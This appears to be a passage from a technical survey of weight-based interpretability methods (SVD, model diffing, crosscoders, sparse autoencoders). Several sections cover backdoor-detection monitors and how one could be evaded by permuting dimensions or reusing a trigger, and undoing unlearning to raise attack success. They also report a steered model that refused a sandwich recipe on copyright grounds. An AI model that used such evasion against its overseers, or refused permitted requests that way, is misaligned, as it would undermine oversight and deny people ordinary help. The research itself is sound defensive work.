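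Their algorithm first picks the concept closest to the direction and subtracts its contribution. It then looks for a concept that matches the remainder, adding a bonus for similarity to the concepts already chosen. Without this bonus, the chosen concepts reconstruct the direction well but are often unrelated. With it, the algorithm decomposed one direction into "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and two similar phrases. Another direction combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that it represents the number two.

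These descriptions require only the weights and a dictionary of concepts, not images. Even with 50 concepts, the sums never reproduced every direction perfectly, but replacing the last layer's directions with the reconstructions had little effect on the model's image classification accuracy.

Gentile and colleagues also used the descriptions to edit the model, which they tested on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as a land bird over water. A language model picked out the directions whose descriptions concerned backgrounds, and the researchers set those directions' singular values to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5 to 82.7 percent overall, and from 47.9 to 70.6 percent on the hardest combination of bird and background. Removing the same number of random directions slightly reduced both figures. This is good evidence that the descriptions were roughly right.

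Another edit, which removed directions related to nudity and violence, was meant to make the model return safe images even for unsafe text queries. The model's success rate rose only from 29.3 to 29.5 percent, compared with 46.3 percent for a version of CLIP trained for the purpose. The edits also covered only the attention heads, and the model's shared space makes directions unusually easy to put into words.

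### Circuits made of singular directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, built circuits from singular directions instead of whole heads. They split every attention and feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small into these directions and gave each one a mask between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions unchanged while using as few directions as possible. Outside the query-key matrices, directions that the mask switched off received activations from an altered prompt rather than zeros, which kept the inputs to later layers close to those they normally receive.

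| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy before and after | Same answer as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient (Mary and John) | 91.3% | 79% and 70% | 77% |
| Complete a range with a later year | 95.2% | Not given | 33% |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 77% and 75% | 86% |

The pronoun result is impressive. The result for years is harder to judge, because a different answer may be another of the many correct years. The chosen directions also reproduced the model's predictions better than the same number of directions with the largest singular values. This agrees with the finding that small singular values matter, and it means that sorting directions by singular value is not enough to find these circuits.

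Ahmad and colleagues found directions with distinct roles within one attention head that helps to name the recipient. On the seventh direction, names scored +3.5 on average and action words such as "gave" scored −4.4. The 28th responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention. The first direction, which has the largest singular value, was the most generic, like Brown's fur detector. It responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of any text as to later ones.

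The method gets its directions from the weights but needs prompts for the masks, so it is not data-free. Its circuits could also fail the adversarial test that the six-subcomponent circuit for "her" failed. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming singular directions match the model's own subroutines.

### Perpendicular directions and overlapping features

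That assumption is questionable because singular vectors are perpendicular, whereas features in superposition overlap. In the introduction's pentagon of five features, SVD would give only two directions, and at most one of them could match a feature exactly.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, reply that a head doesn't have to represent every feature, only those it uses to decide where to attend. Suppose it should attend when the current token has feature a and an earlier token has feature b. The score aᵀW_QK b must be high, so W_QK b should point towards a. It should not point towards other features, because they would then raise the score too. By the same reasoning, W_QKᵀa should point towards b. Multiplying b by W_QK and then by its transpose therefore returns a multiple of b:

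W_QKᵀW_QK b ≈ cb

This equation is what makes b a singular vector, with a as its partner on the other side.

They tested the idea on a small model that had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the model arranged the features in ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. They then added a head that had to respond to one pair of features. After training, the head's top singular vectors matched these two features, which had become perpendicular to all the others. The other 18 still overlapped in the remaining eight dimensions. In a larger version, 100 features shared 50 dimensions, and all 40 features that the head used matched singular vectors.

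Franco and colleagues also prove that the match is exact when the head uses one pair and the features spread evenly in all directions. The match is approximate when the features overlap only a little. In another theorem, the head is fixed and the features can vary. If overlap is penalized, the best arrangement has the features perpendicular to each other.

In the larger version, the head had to respond to each pair with a different strength, because SVD can't separate the directions of two equal singular values. Any rotation of the two is equally valid. The experiments also have only one head, which uses no more features than it has dimensions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 5,120 heads share one residual stream. For SVD to recover the features there, each head's features would have to be nearly perpendicular to one another, for every head at once.

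Real models provide only indirect evidence, since nobody has a list of their true features. If singular vectors match features, a head's score for two tokens should come from only a few singular directions, because each token has only a few of the relevant features. Franco and colleagues report this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia, but a head with a few dominant singular values might show something similar even without such a match. The objection that singular vectors need not match features is weaker for attention heads than it first appears, but it still applies to feed-forward layers, which Franco and colleagues' argument doesn't cover.

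### SVD in feed-forward layers

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) applies SVD to feed-forward matrices. It treats each resulting piece as a "detector" that responds to an input pattern and an "effector" that writes the response, then measures how much each piece contributes to the model's predictions. In the GPT-2 family, the paper reports finding the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train sparse dictionaries.

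The speed is easy to believe because SVD requires no training. But the pieces may not be the right ones, because SVD ignores the nonlinear function between a feed-forward layer's two matrices. A piece can therefore describe one matrix accurately without describing the layer.

Another way around the perpendicular constraint is to cut a matrix into blocks of columns and split each block separately, so that directions from different blocks can overlap. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, a short paper from a small company, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with open weights. They measured the share of a layer's output along each direction, beyond the share along a random direction. For the attention output matrix in layer 18, the average was 0.383 with blocks and 0.102 with ordinary SVD.

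The comparison overstates the advantage of blocks. At the default settings, the matrix has four blocks with two directions each. The eight ordinary directions are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1 or average more than 0.125. Their actual average is 0.102, so together they account for about 82 percent of the output. The shares for the block directions add up to more than 3 only because those directions overlap, so the same signal is counted several times.

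Manvi and Tajreen also report that all 182 combinations of matrix and layer passed their tests. The tests are lenient. A rank correlation of 0.05 is enough to pass one of them, and the program tries several block sizes and keeps the best result that passes. For two of the seven types of matrix, the original weights failed, so they tested substitutes derived partly from activations. They don't claim that the directions have meanings a person could name.

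### How large the results are

Singular values are among the smallest useful results of analyzing weights. A Llama query matrix takes up 134 MB, while its 8,192 singular values take up 33 kB at 32 bits each. The model has 80 layers with seven matrices in each. The key and value matrices have 1,024 singular values each and the other five have 8,192, so the full set for the model takes up 14 MB.

The table assumes four bytes for each number, token or concept. "Llama" is the 70-billion-parameter model.

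| Product | What the analysis reads | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values, one Llama query matrix | Weights | 33 kB |
| Singular values, all 560 Llama matrices | Weights | 14 MB |
| Ten closest tokens per output direction, all heads in GPT-2 small | Weights | 369 kB |
| The same for Llama | Weights | 26 MB |
| Five weighted concepts per direction, last four layers of CLIP | Weights | 164 kB |
| Masks for one task, all directions in GPT-2 small | Weights and activations | 148 kB |

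At RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour, the singular values of one query matrix would take five minutes to send, and those of the whole Llama model would take about 34 hours. The lists of tokens would take nearly three days. These times don't include the singular vectors, because releasing them along with the singular values would mean releasing the weights.

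## What can be learned by comparing two versions of a model?

The singular directions of a weight matrix reflect everything the model has learned, so it is hard to pick out the effects of one stage of training. Comparing two checkpoints makes this easier. Developers usually train a base model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it to hold conversations, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue that because fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training, its effects should be more limited and easier to interpret than a whole model.

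Researchers call comparing two versions of a model "model diffing". In its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, Anthropic used model diffing to track how the model's awareness of being evaluated emerged during training (cited in Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*).

Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from the other's requires no text. Comparing activations does, but it shows what the change does on real inputs.

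### Subtracting the weights

Let W_base be a matrix before fine-tuning and W_tuned the same matrix afterwards. The difference is:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

For any input a, the product ΔW a is the exact change fine-tuning made to the matrix's output. Suppose fine-tuning raises the last weight of the introduction's matrix from 1 to 1.5, so that its rows are (1, 2) and (2, 1.5). The difference has rows (0, 0) and (0, 0.5), and its SVD has a single piece, which adds half of the second input to the second word's score. The SVD of the new matrix is much less helpful, because both singular values have changed, from 3 and 1 to 3.27 and 0.77, and both pairs of directions have rotated.

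There is reason to expect a few directions to dominate the difference in real models too. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) consider a matrix trained repeatedly on a single input vector v. Each training step subtracts a multiple of gvᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that step. Because v is the same at every step, the total change has rank one and responds only to the part of an input that lies along v. Real training uses many inputs, but something that recurs throughout the fine-tuning data, such as a particular phrase, should still produce a strong direction in the difference.

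### Leading directions as an alarm

Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to detect behaviour that someone has trained into a model without announcing it. In each layer, they compute ΔW for the two matrices that write to the residual stream: the attention output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix. For each ΔW, they keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, which gives 40 per layer.

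The method then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. The lowest and highest values for each direction define its normal range. If a later input produces a similarity outside the range for any direction, the monitor raises an alarm.

After n − 1 normal samples, the next one has a 1 in n chance of being the lowest so far on any given direction, and the same chance of being the highest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions. With 50,000 samples, the limit is about 5 percent, and the measured rates were lower.

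The method's main test was on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In other tests, the monitor had to detect questions about a topic the model had supposedly unlearned.

| Fine-tuning | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| Backdoor by LoRA, several alternative triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
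| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, two types of trigger | 100% | 0.56% and 0.59% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, several alternative triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Backdoor by poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning of harmful content in general | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The paper summarises the backdoor results as 93 to 100 percent, which leaves out the 66.7 percent in its table. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in the ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the experiment with nonsense triggers, the rate rose only to 69.7 percent, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

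The figures also apply only to the first time the monitor encounters a trigger. Each alarm widens the range the monitor treats as normal, so it could miss a second use of the same trigger unless somebody acts on the first alarm.

In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoors began to work reliably after about 250 training steps, but the monitor flagged every trigger of two types after 100 steps. It apparently flags text that the model trained on, even if that text hasn't yet changed the model's behaviour. The monitor can therefore give an early warning, but an alarm doesn't prove that the model will misbehave.

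Removing a direction from the activations can undo the fine-tuning. In the model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, this restored 77 percent of the original score on a biology test and 39 percent on a cybersecurity test. In the model that had unlearned harmful content, changing the activations along such directions and adding a short prefix to the prompt raised the attack success rate from 9.6 to 82 percent. A short list of directions can therefore be dangerous to release, even though it contains very little of the model.

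### Finding out what a direction means

An alarm can work without anyone knowing what its directions represent. To interpret the directions, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest. A language model then summarised in at most ten words what those conversations had in common.

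Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other two models had one or two each. When tested on 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, and the others used them in 26 and 6 percent. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

The summaries are less reliable as a guide to what the training data contains. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 percent of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, which is public, but none of the model's directions had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that data can be present without changing a model's behaviour. That is plausible, but it makes the absence of a direction hard to interpret.

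The method doesn't require the fine-tuning data, so it is described as data-free, but it isn't data-free in the stricter sense used here. The directions come from the weights alone, while the normal ranges and the summaries require running the model on text. If no conversation contains the trigger, the summaries can't reveal the backdoor.

The subtraction also works only if the same position means the same thing in both checkpoints. Someone hiding a backdoor could reorder the dimensions of the residual stream and rearrange all the matrices to match. The model would behave exactly as before, but ΔW would be meaningless, though Zhong and Raghunathan point out that it would also be suspiciously large. A developer comparing its own checkpoints has little reason to worry about this, but an outside auditor would have to check for it.

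### New directions from low-rank fine-tuning

How much we can learn from the difference between two versions depends on the kind of fine-tuning. LoRA's change to a weight matrix, ΔW, is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If the rank is 16, ΔW has at most 16 directions, so the 20 that the monitor keeps for each matrix include all of them. Full fine-tuning can change every direction, so those 20 may miss part of the change.

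The two methods also change the weight matrix in different ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with those of the original. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. Such vectors can exist even though the original vectors together span the whole space, because a vector that draws equally on 8,192 perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 0.011 with each.

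In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, LoRA added intruder dimensions among the ten leading singular vectors at ranks up to at least 256, but none at rank 2,048. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, even with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. It mostly made small adjustments to existing directions.

Someone with only the fine-tuned weights may be able to spot some low-rank fine-tuning, but will usually need the base weights to see what full fine-tuning changed. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor without subtracting the base weights, it worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

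A prominent new direction may not represent the skill that fine-tuning was meant to teach. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular values of intruder dimensions, the models got much better at predicting the kind of text they were originally trained on, and lost very little of the new skill. These directions seem to contribute more to forgetting than to the new skill.

### Averaging the difference in activations

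Researchers can also subtract one version's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tests this on 33 models, each fine-tuned to have one peculiar trait, with base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained to treat a false fact as true, six to give harmful advice, six to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one to express a love of cats.

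The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text unrelated to the trait. At the middle layer, they subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all passages, which gave one vector for each of the five token positions.

They interpreted the vectors in three ways. They multiplied each one by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model name what the vector represents. Finally, they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model wrote, which is called steering. When they steered a model trained on false facts about cakes and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about a method for baking cakes.

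To reduce the role of human judgement, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send prompts to both models. The agent did more than twice as well as agents that could only send prompts at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

Overfitting probably explains this. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions during training by making words about cakes more likely in every context, even in text about something else. Removing the average difference made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data but better at predicting unrelated text, as expected if they had overfitted.

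Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although in some cases the model then learned the intended trait less well. Companies fine-tune commercial models on many subjects at once, so there may be no consistent shift in activations to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* draws this conclusion and warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models given ordinary chat training. The objection applies to any method that has succeeded only on narrowly fine-tuned models. Simply averaging the activation differences works so well on them that a more complicated method's success is weak evidence that it would work on a commercial model.

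### One dictionary for two models

An average can reveal a constant change, but chat training also produces changes that appear only in certain contexts, such as a refusal after a dangerous request. A crosscoder looks for these by learning a single sparse dictionary for both models. For each input, it reads the activations of both and gives every feature j one strength, f_j, which the two models share. Each feature has two directions, one per model, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild both activations:

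base activation ≈ f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + … + constant

chat activation ≈ f₁d₁(chat) + f₂d₂(chat) + … + constant

In the original design, training minimises this loss:

loss = ½E(base) + ½E(chat) + μ Σ f_j (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖)

E measures the error in rebuilding each activation. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and μ sets its weight. If a feature is useful only for the chat model, its base direction costs something and achieves nothing, so training should shrink that direction to zero. Researchers therefore classify features by comparing the lengths of their two directions:

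score = ½ [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / (the larger of the two lengths)]

A score of 0 means the feature belongs only to the base model, 0.5 means both models use it equally, and 1 means it belongs only to the chat model. For lengths of 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the score is 0.975. Minder and colleagues count anything above 0.9 as chat-only.

### Why many "new" features were not new

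A feature may be present in the base model even if its base direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues found two ways the sparsity penalty can cause this.

One problem is shrinkage, which can make a feature that the base model has in a weak form appear to be new. Suppose a feature is present at strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, f is 1, μ is 0.2, and E is the squared error. Leaving the feature out of the base model's reconstruction adds ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 to the loss, while including it adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so training leaves it out.

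The other is called decoupling. If both models have a feature at strength 1, the crosscoder can store it once, with two directions of length 1, for a penalty of 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 0.4. It can also store it as two separate features, one for each model, for a penalty of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The loss is the same either way, but the second arrangement makes one shared feature look like two features, each exclusive to one model.

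Minder and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. For each chat-only feature, they calculated how much of its chat direction was present in the base model's activations. The original design labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed this test.

They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs, about 100 per input in this experiment. A short direction no longer incurs a penalty, which removes the main cause of shrinkage. Splitting one feature in two now takes two of the roughly 100 places, which discourages decoupling. Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder passed the test.

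The new crosscoder's scores also predicted which features matter to behaviour. Minder and colleagues added some of the chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much the resulting predictions differed from the chat model's own. They ranked the same number of features, 3,176, by score and tested the top and bottom halves separately. For the first few tokens of a reply, adding the top half reduced this difference by 50 percent, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6 percent. With the original crosscoder, the features with the highest scores did no better than the rest.

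Some of the features are easy to understand. One responds when a user says something false, another when a user asks about the model's own feelings, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40 percent respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations only at those markers and the base model's everywhere else worked at least as well as adding the top half of the features.

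The crosscoder's dictionary still misses much of the difference between the models. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild contained at least as much of that difference as the part it rebuilt. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that now responds to different text, so it can't show that a feature is new.

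### Looking for small changes

Rebuilding activations gives priority to features that are common and strong. A narrow change in behaviour may involve a feature that is rare and weak, which even BatchTopK will tend to ignore. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss for the difference itself:

delta loss = ‖(tuned activation − base activation) − Σ f_j (d_j(tuned) − d_j(base))‖²

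The sum leaves out the shared features, for which the researchers reserve a fifth of the dictionary, so only the remaining features can explain the difference between the models. The researchers also make this difference larger by having the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then running both models on all the answers.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten fine-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each, they examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if a feature could strengthen or weaken the behaviour trained into the model, and if the texts that activated it most were also about the right subject.

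| Method | Models where it found the trained-in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active features | 4 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active features | 4 of 10 |

The third figure may be too low, because the paper names five models on which that crosscoder succeeded. This wouldn't change the ranking.

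One of the ten models had learned the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model disagreed with the claim, but agreed when the researchers added the feature's direction to its activations. In several other cases, the feature could also produce the trained-in behaviour in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning often activates something already in the base model.

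A method designed to find small differences might report differences that don't exist. To test this, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model. They used a score similar to the one above, on which 0.5 means that both models use a feature equally. Every feature outside the shared group scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected behaviour in a consistent way.

The paper's claim of zero false positives depends on an unusual definition. It counts a false positive when a method finds no working feature in a model, which most people would call a miss. By the usual meaning, there were false positives, because in most of the models only one of the three candidates affected behaviour. This hardly reduces the method's usefulness, since checking three candidates is little work.

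By default, the training text included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have. The researchers repeated two of the experiments without that data and found features with the same effects.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper also compares its results with plain activation differences. A language model graded how well each method revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The scores were similar except for the model fine-tuned to express a love of cats, where the plain differences did better. The plain-difference method relied on an agent that kept questioning the models, while Delta-Crosscoder produced a fixed set of features and examples, which is an advantage on a system that accepts only submitted jobs. But all ten models are of kinds that the average activation difference already exposes, so the result doesn't show that Delta-Crosscoder would find an unwanted trait in a model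 with broader training.

### Comparing models with different designs

Subtracting one model's weights from another's requires matrices of the same shape. Even if the shapes match, weights at the same position in two independently trained models don't correspond to each other. A crosscoder avoids the problem because it gives each feature a separate direction in each model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken made the first such comparison with a dedicated-feature crosscoder. They divide the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features before training starts. The crosscoder rebuilds model A's activations only from the A-only and shared features, and model B's only from the B-only and shared features. The loss is:

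loss = ‖error for A‖² + ‖error for B‖² + α × auxiliary loss

An A-only feature has no direction in model B, so reducing the error for B puts no pressure on it to become shared.

They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters. The models divide text into tokens differently, so a program first had to match up stretches of text. One feature found only in Qwen was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. A feature for American exceptionalism appeared only in Llama.

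In a second comparison, the researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that makes the model refuse requests for copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier work had led them to look for the political features, but they hadn't expected this one, so it is better evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

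Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most features in the exclusive groups don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method for a first screening. Results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs with the same settings, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. In early experiments, the method had trouble comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison a developer would need most often.

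"Exclusive" here also means only that Llama has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. Llama certainly still has information about the Chinese Communist Party.

### What the comparisons read and return

Subtracting weights requires both checkpoints, which total 280 GB for two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The subtraction can be done one matrix at a time, without running either model. Activation methods have to run both checkpoints on the same text. The plain average used 50,000 tokens, while Delta-Crosscoder used about 200 million. Saving one layer's activations for 200 million tokens from two Llama-sized models would take 6.6 TB, so the crosscoder would have to be trained where the weights are stored.

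The sizes below are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 16 bits per number. The descriptions take up about 60 bytes each.

| Product | What the analysis reads | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference, one query matrix | Both sets of weights | 134 MB |
| Rank-16 update, one query matrix | Both sets of weights | 0.5 MB |
| Rank-16 updates, all 560 matrices | Both sets of weights | 414 MB |
| 40 leading output directions in each layer | Both sets of weights | 52 MB |
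| Ten-word descriptions of those 3,200 directions | Both sets of weights, and the tuned model's activations | 190 kB |
| Average activation difference, five tokens, one layer | Both models' activations | 82 kB |
| Crosscoder with 131,072 features, one layer | Both models' activations | 8.6 GB |
| Three features from it, with both directions | Both models' activations | 98 kB |

The rank-16 update is small because it consists of two thin matrices with 16 × 8,192 numbers each, or 262,144 in total, compared with 67 million in the query matrix. At RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour, sending the update would take about 80 minutes, and sending the average activation difference would take 12 minutes. Sending the updates for all 560 matrices would take six weeks, and anyone who already had the base model could add the updates to it to get the fine-tuned model.

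## What does training a sparse dictionary require from the model?

Crosscoders extend the sparse autoencoder, which learns from one model's activations at a single point, such as the residual stream after layer 40. Researchers need the model's weights to produce those activations, and again to check whether the finished dictionary describes anything the model uses. The training itself needs only the saved activations, which take up a very large file.

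### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder uses those strengths to build an approximation of the activation, x̂. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe Google DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models and define the two halves like this:

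f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is the direction used to measure one feature's strength in the input, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the output. The two b terms are constants, and σ is a sparsity rule that sets most strengths to zero.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features. "French" has the direction (1, 0), "cooking" has (0, 1) and "French cooking" has (0.6, 0.8). The encoder and decoder use the same direction for each feature, and the constants are zero. For the activation (3, 4.5), the encoder's dot products are 3, 4.5 and 5.4. If all three features stayed on, the decoder would return (6.24, 8.82), about twice the activation. Removing every strength below 5 leaves only "French cooking", and the decoder returns (3.24, 4.32).

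Training adjusts the matrices, the constants and any thresholds to minimise a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

In the example, using "French cooking" alone leaves a squared error of 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09. If λ is 0.1, the total loss is 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19. Using "French" and "cooking" together rebuilds the activation perfectly but gives a loss of 0.2, so training pushes toward the single feature. If λ is 0.05, the loss is 0.14 for the single feature and 0.10 for the pair, so training pushes toward the pair.

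The researcher chooses λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, so the features in a dictionary depend partly on that choice. A dictionary may have a single feature for French cooking even if the model never represents French cooking as a unit. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the sparsity penalty leads large dictionaries to learn common combinations of features instead of new features.

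Three sparsity rules are common:

| Rule | Strengths it keeps | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All positive ones | Sum of the strengths |
| TopK | The k largest | None needed |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold learned for each feature | Number of active features |

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* used the ReLU rule, whose penalty makes every strength slightly too small. In the example, with λ at 0.1, the best strength for "French cooking" would be 5.35 instead of 5.4. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by using TopK, which also lets researchers set the number of active features directly. JumpReLU, the rule in Gemma Scope, lets that number vary from token to token. Lieberum and colleagues report that human raters found TopK and JumpReLU features about equally easy to interpret.

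### Imitating a layer

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but its target is a feed-forward layer's output instead of its own input:

loss = ‖layer's output − transcoder's output‖² + sparsity penalty

Part of a feed-forward layer's computation is nearly linear, and a transcoder can waste many features on imitating it. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) therefore also trained skip transcoders, which add a term W_skip x to the output. The matrix W_skip handles the linear part, leaving the features to describe the rest. This reduced the reconstruction error for the same number of active features.

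A model may also build up one feature over several layers, and separate transcoders would then list it several times. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature read at one layer and write to the output of that layer and every later one. If f_k contains the strengths of the features that read at layer k, the approximate output of layer ℓ is:

ŷ_ℓ = b_ℓ + W₁→ℓ f₁ + W₂→ℓ f₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ f_ℓ

A cross-layer transcoder needs a decoder matrix for each layer's own output and one for every pair of an earlier and a later layer. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 80 separate transcoders with 16,384 features each would take up 43 GB at 16 bits per number. A cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features per layer would have 3,240 decoder matrices instead of 80 and take up 891 GB, more than six times as much as the model. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the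 two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features led to one prediction on one prompt. To build it, researchers run the model on the prompt and record where each attention head attends. They then replace the feed-forward layers with transcoders and hold the attention patterns fixed. With the patterns fixed, each active feature makes a simple additive contribution to the input of every later feature:

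contribution = strength of earlier feature × (its write direction · later feature's read direction)

If the earlier feature has strength 2 and writes along (1, 0.5), and the later one reads along (0.5, 1), the dot product of the two directions is 1 and the contribution is 2 × 1 = 2. If the later feature's total input is 2.5, the earlier feature accounts for 80 percent of it. Features can also influence later tokens through attention. If a head places half its attention on the earlier feature's token and copies the direction unchanged, it passes on a contribution of 1.

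The full graph is too large to read, so a program removes the features that have little influence on the predicted token. McDougall and colleagues built such graphs for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and found that cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than separate transcoders to account for the same share of the influence. This agrees with Anthropic's earlier results.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why a head attended to a particular token. It also describes the transcoders, which only approximate the model. Bushnaq and colleagues say transcoders have significantly advanced our understanding of a model's representations, but object that transcoders compute in a different form from the original layers, which makes it hard to trace a transcoder's computation back to the model's weights.

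### From text to tested features

Training and testing a dictionary takes five steps:

| Step | What it uses | Needs the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Record activations | Text | Yes |
| Shuffle them | Recorded activations | No |
| Fit the dictionary | Recorded activations | No |
| Label the features | Text, feature strengths and another language model | No |
| Test the features | Prompts and the dictionary | Yes |

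**Recording.** Researchers run the model on text and save the activations at the chosen point. Gemma Scope used the same kind of text that Google had used to train its first Gemma models. It did not save activations for the markers at the beginning and end of each text.

**Shuffling.** Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and tend to have similar activations, so training on them in order would give unrepresentative batches. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million. They suspect that shuffling everything together would help little, but they didn't test this. A group that size would take up 16 GB for one layer of the Llama model.

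To fit the dictionary, the training program reads a batch of activations, rebuilds them and adjusts the dictionary. It never runs the language model. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features, training on one batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

Fitting a dictionary can't always be separated from running the model. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few dictionaries with a loss that also measured how much the rebuilt activations changed the model's predictions. Calculating that loss and its gradients requires running the rest of the model, so this kind of training needs the weights throughout.

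**Labelling.** As with subcomponents, a language model describes each feature from texts that activate it. To check each description, McDougall and colleagues gave the language model a mixture of texts and asked it to pick out those that would activate the feature. Descriptions of rarely active features tended to score slightly higher on this test than those of frequently active ones.

Descriptions of features can be too broad. Gao and colleagues' 2024 paper mentions a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every use of "stop" still scored highly under an earlier grading method, because that method gave too little weight to false positives.

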